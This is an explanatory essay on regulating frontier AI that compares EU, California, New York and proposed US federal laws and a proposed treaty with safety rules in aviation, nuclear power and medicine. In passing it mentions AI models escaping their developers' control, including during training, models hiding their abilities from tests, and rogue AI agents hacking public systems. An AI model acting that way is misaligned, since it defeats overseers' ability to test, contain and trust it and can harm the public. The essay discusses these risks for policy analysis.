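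Aguirre would regulate AI systems according to their properties, with the strictest rules for those that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. A system that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any scientist is superhuman but narrow, so it would face lighter rules. He also wants strict liability for the most dangerous systems, so that developers would have to pay for any harm even if they had been careful. That would encourage caution about harms a company can afford to pay for, but nobody could enforce liability after human extinction.

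### Aeroplanes, reactors and medicines

In other fields, regulators have turned these tests into numbers. Before an airliner can carry passengers, its maker has to show that each kind of failure likely to destroy it, considered separately, is extremely improbable, which regulators take to mean less than one chance in a billion per hour of flight. If a thousand aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, a failure exactly at the limit would have about a 9 percent chance of happening even once in those 90 million hours.

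The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for less than one seriously damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. With just over 90 American reactors, that allows roughly one such accident a century. The commission also aims to keep the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident, for people who live nearby, to no more than a thousandth of their risk from all other accidents. Those people have not individually agreed to the reactor, so the goal keeps its danger very small compared with the dangers they already live with.

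The FDA has companies test a new drug on increasingly large groups of people. After animal tests, a company usually gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people, then to up to several hundred, and finally to as many as 3,000. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. The process often takes more than ten years, and Thierer would point out that some patients die waiting for drugs that turn out to work.

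By these standards, the risks that AI researchers describe are enormous. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that accepting a 10 percent chance of extinction would be completely inconsistent with how governments treat other dangers. They note that the nuclear industry and others guard strictly against risks hundreds of times less likely that would kill millions of times fewer people.

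But AI regulators could not simply adopt the aviation limit. Engineers can estimate a one-in-a-billion risk because they have tested individual parts many thousands of times and studied decades of crashes. There are no superintelligences to study in this way. A developer who put the risk of losing control at one in a billion would be guessing, as would a critic who put it at one in ten. Regulators could still place the burden of proof on the company that wants to go ahead, as they do in all three fields.

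They could also copy the timing of existing permission rules. An aircraft company may design any plane on a computer but needs permission to fly a prototype. A chemist may make a new compound but needs permission to give it to people. In both cases, the law requires permission at about the point where the invention could first hurt somebody.

### The laws in force

No general law in Europe or the United States requires companies to get approval before they build or release a frontier model. Lawmakers have mostly asked for disclosure and testing, and they use the amount of computation spent on training to decide which models to cover.

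Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect its weights from theft and report serious incidents. It does not need the Commission's permission to proceed, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to make them restrict or withdraw a model.

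California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the European figure. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The state can fine a company that breaks its own published plan, but SB 53 gives no official the power to halt a model for being dangerous.

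New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's law, so it too relies on published plans and incident reports.

Human extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people as California's threshold of 50 deaths. The law's definition covers disasters of either size, and a company's duties are the same for both. A company would comply with the law if it published a frank plan for managing a 10 percent risk of extinction and followed it.

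### The bills in Congress

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. They developed it from a much broader 269-page draft that also covered jobs and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow (Targeted News Service).

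The July version uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out duties that grow with a company's size. All frontier developers would have to publish reports on new models and disclose critical incidents. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and earned more than $50 million, would also need a yearly audit. A company with $10 billion of spending and $5 billion of revenue would have to hire a government-licensed verifier with access to its unredacted records. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that only this last group would be judged on whether its safety practices were adequate, while the others would just have to follow the plans they had chosen.

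The verifier would apply the definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which treats precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. Under Bostrom's calculations, precautions that left a risk of 90 percent or more could pass that test if the verifier counted 1,400-year lives among the benefits. A verifier is unlikely to go that far, but the definition sets no upper limit on the risk and does not take into account whether the people who bear the risk are the ones who would benefit.

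Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, its use inside the company or its release if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding of danger. The company could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

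On 16 October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Under this draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to order a halt, and could do so only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent and met thresholds like California's. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that no other agency or official could suspend a model. Independent evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would check the companies' models and would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

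Critics objected to Anthropic's draft bill at once. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, complains that evaluators would certify themselves, with no licence and no official standards. A court deciding whether to block a model would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of letting the model go ahead. He also thought the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court to restrict a frontier model, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk.

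Anthropic has some reason to distrust officials after its dispute with the Department of Defense over military uses of Claude. A government that can suspend any model it calls dangerous could use that power to punish a company it dislikes. The FRONTIER Act addresses this risk reasonably well by making orders expire and letting companies challenge them afterwards. Anthropic's draft would require a court hearing before the order, which is a serious drawback if the danger is days away. Hashim also says the draft has better rules than the FRONTIER Act on security, escaped models and AI that automates AI research. Anthropic has since said that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and will change.

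Both bills would override the main duties in California's and New York's laws. Scott Peters, who supports the FRONTIER Act, wants uniform national standards rather than fifty sets of rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). But if the states could no longer act, people who thought the federal rules too weak could turn only to Congress.

*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. Developers could not release an advanced system unless they took part. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate Senate draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe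 models.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes furthest. It would prohibit superintelligence, and individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. It would also pause other advanced development until a new cabinet-level department had rules and a process for reviewing models. After the pause, advanced work would need a permit, and the department could move the threshold as the technology changed (Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*).

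The bill defines superintelligence much more broadly than usual, to include any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. It provides for the supervised destruction of superintelligent systems, and a prosecutor could argue that these already include the best models on the market. Voters who supported a ban on machines far cleverer than any human might not expect it to take away the AI assistants they use at work.

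Democrats won control of Congress in November, which makes strict rules more likely. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump has called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

| Law or proposal | What developers must do | Is approval needed first? | Who can stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents | No | The European Commission |
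| California's SB 53 (in force) | Publish plans and reports, report incidents | No | Nobody under this law |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish plans, report incidents | No | Nobody under this law |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July version) | Publish reports; larger companies also need audits or licensed verifiers | No | The Secretary of Commerce, if the danger is imminent |
| Anthropic's draft (unrevised) | Submit to outside evaluators | No | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
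| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Take part in federal assessment | Participation is a condition of release | The government, if a developer does not take part |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Stop advanced work until rules exist, then get permits | Yes, and superintelligence is banned | The new department |

### What an enforceable ban would involve

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders have long warned that superintelligence would kill everyone. Their proposed treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The ban would start at a hundredth of the threshold for California's reporting rules. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the proposed limit to train, so the treaty would ban training another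 model like it, although people could keep using existing ones.

The United States and China would lead the coalition and run its executive council. Inspectors would track AI chips from the factory, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored site. If each chip did 10^15 operations a second, about half its top speed, 16 of them would pass 10^22 operations, the level that needs approval, in about a week, and would take two years to reach the banned level. A small company could therefore use unmonitored chips to train a model without the required approval, but it would struggle to build anything near the frontier with them.

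The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms could produce a dangerous model from less computation. Thierer's objections are strongest here, because banning research means telling scientists which ideas they may not pursue, while counting chips does not. Scher and colleagues reply that governments already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons, and they want the limits to be as narrow as possible. They admit that the treaty would mean giving up some benefits of AI and would create some risk of authoritarian control, though they expect the present race to create a greater one.

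A country that acted alone would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

### Thresholds that age

Lawmakers like to count operations because a company can estimate the number before training begins. But the same amount of computation produces more capable models every year. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take only 10^24 in a little over four years, and a law with a fixed threshold of 10^26 would no longer require its maker to report it.

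Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would review the threshold every two years and could raise it to exempt developers whose models had become ordinary, but they could not lower it. If a new method made dangerous models possible with less computation, they would need Congress to lower it. The financial thresholds have a similar gap, because a small company using such a method might never spend $1 billion. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold, and can also single out a model below it.

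Legislators could instead regulate what a model can do, such as help an amateur make a virus. This is closer to what people fear, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists, and some models may hide what they can do. The two methods work better together. Officials can use the amount of computation to decide which projects to examine, then use tests to decide how strict to be.

### Before training or before release?

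A company that asks for permission to release a finished model can show what it does. But by then it has spent the money, and officials will feel the same pressure that Austrian voters felt over their finished power station. The model could also hurt people well before release, since the company may have been using it for months. Hawley and Blumenthal told congressional leaders that swarms of rogue AI agents had recently hacked into public websites and systems, which a model can do without being on sale.

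Asking for permission before training avoids these problems but gives officials much less to judge, because they couldn't know what the model would be like. They could still examine how big a jump the company was making, how it would contain the model, and which test results would make it stop.

American nuclear law has long provided for one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. A frontier developer could likewise need permission to train a model, then to use it internally, and then to release it, with stronger evidence required each time. Requiring three approvals would slow companies down, so it would be excessive for most models. For an attempt at superintelligence, the approval to train matters most, because the later approvals would be pointless if the system escaped during training.

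### Officials who know less than the companies

Requiring permission does little good if the official who grants it can't judge the application. Two of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, although American regulators had certified the design. The regulators had let Boeing's own staff do much of the checking and had not fully understood new software that pushed the nose down. This happened even though aviation is an old field with thousands of experts. In AI, most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them, which pay far more than a government could.

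Private evaluators could supply some of the missing knowledge, but companies would choose and pay them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome checks at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act would make verifiers prove they are independent of the industry, and the government could revoke their licences if models they had verified turned out to be unsafe. That threat works for harms that a country can survive. But a stricter independence rule would leave fewer eligible people who know enough to do the work.

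A regulator can notice that a product's maker hasn't proved it safe, even if she can't prove it is dangerous. In September 1960, Frances Kelsey had just started work at the FDA when she received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already in use in many other countries. She did not know, and could not have shown, that it caused birth defects. But she thought the evidence of safety was too weak and kept asking for more, until doctors abroad linked the drug to babies born with malformed limbs. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official with the same doubts about an AI model could hold it back only by finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and under Anthropic's draft she would have to persuade a judge.
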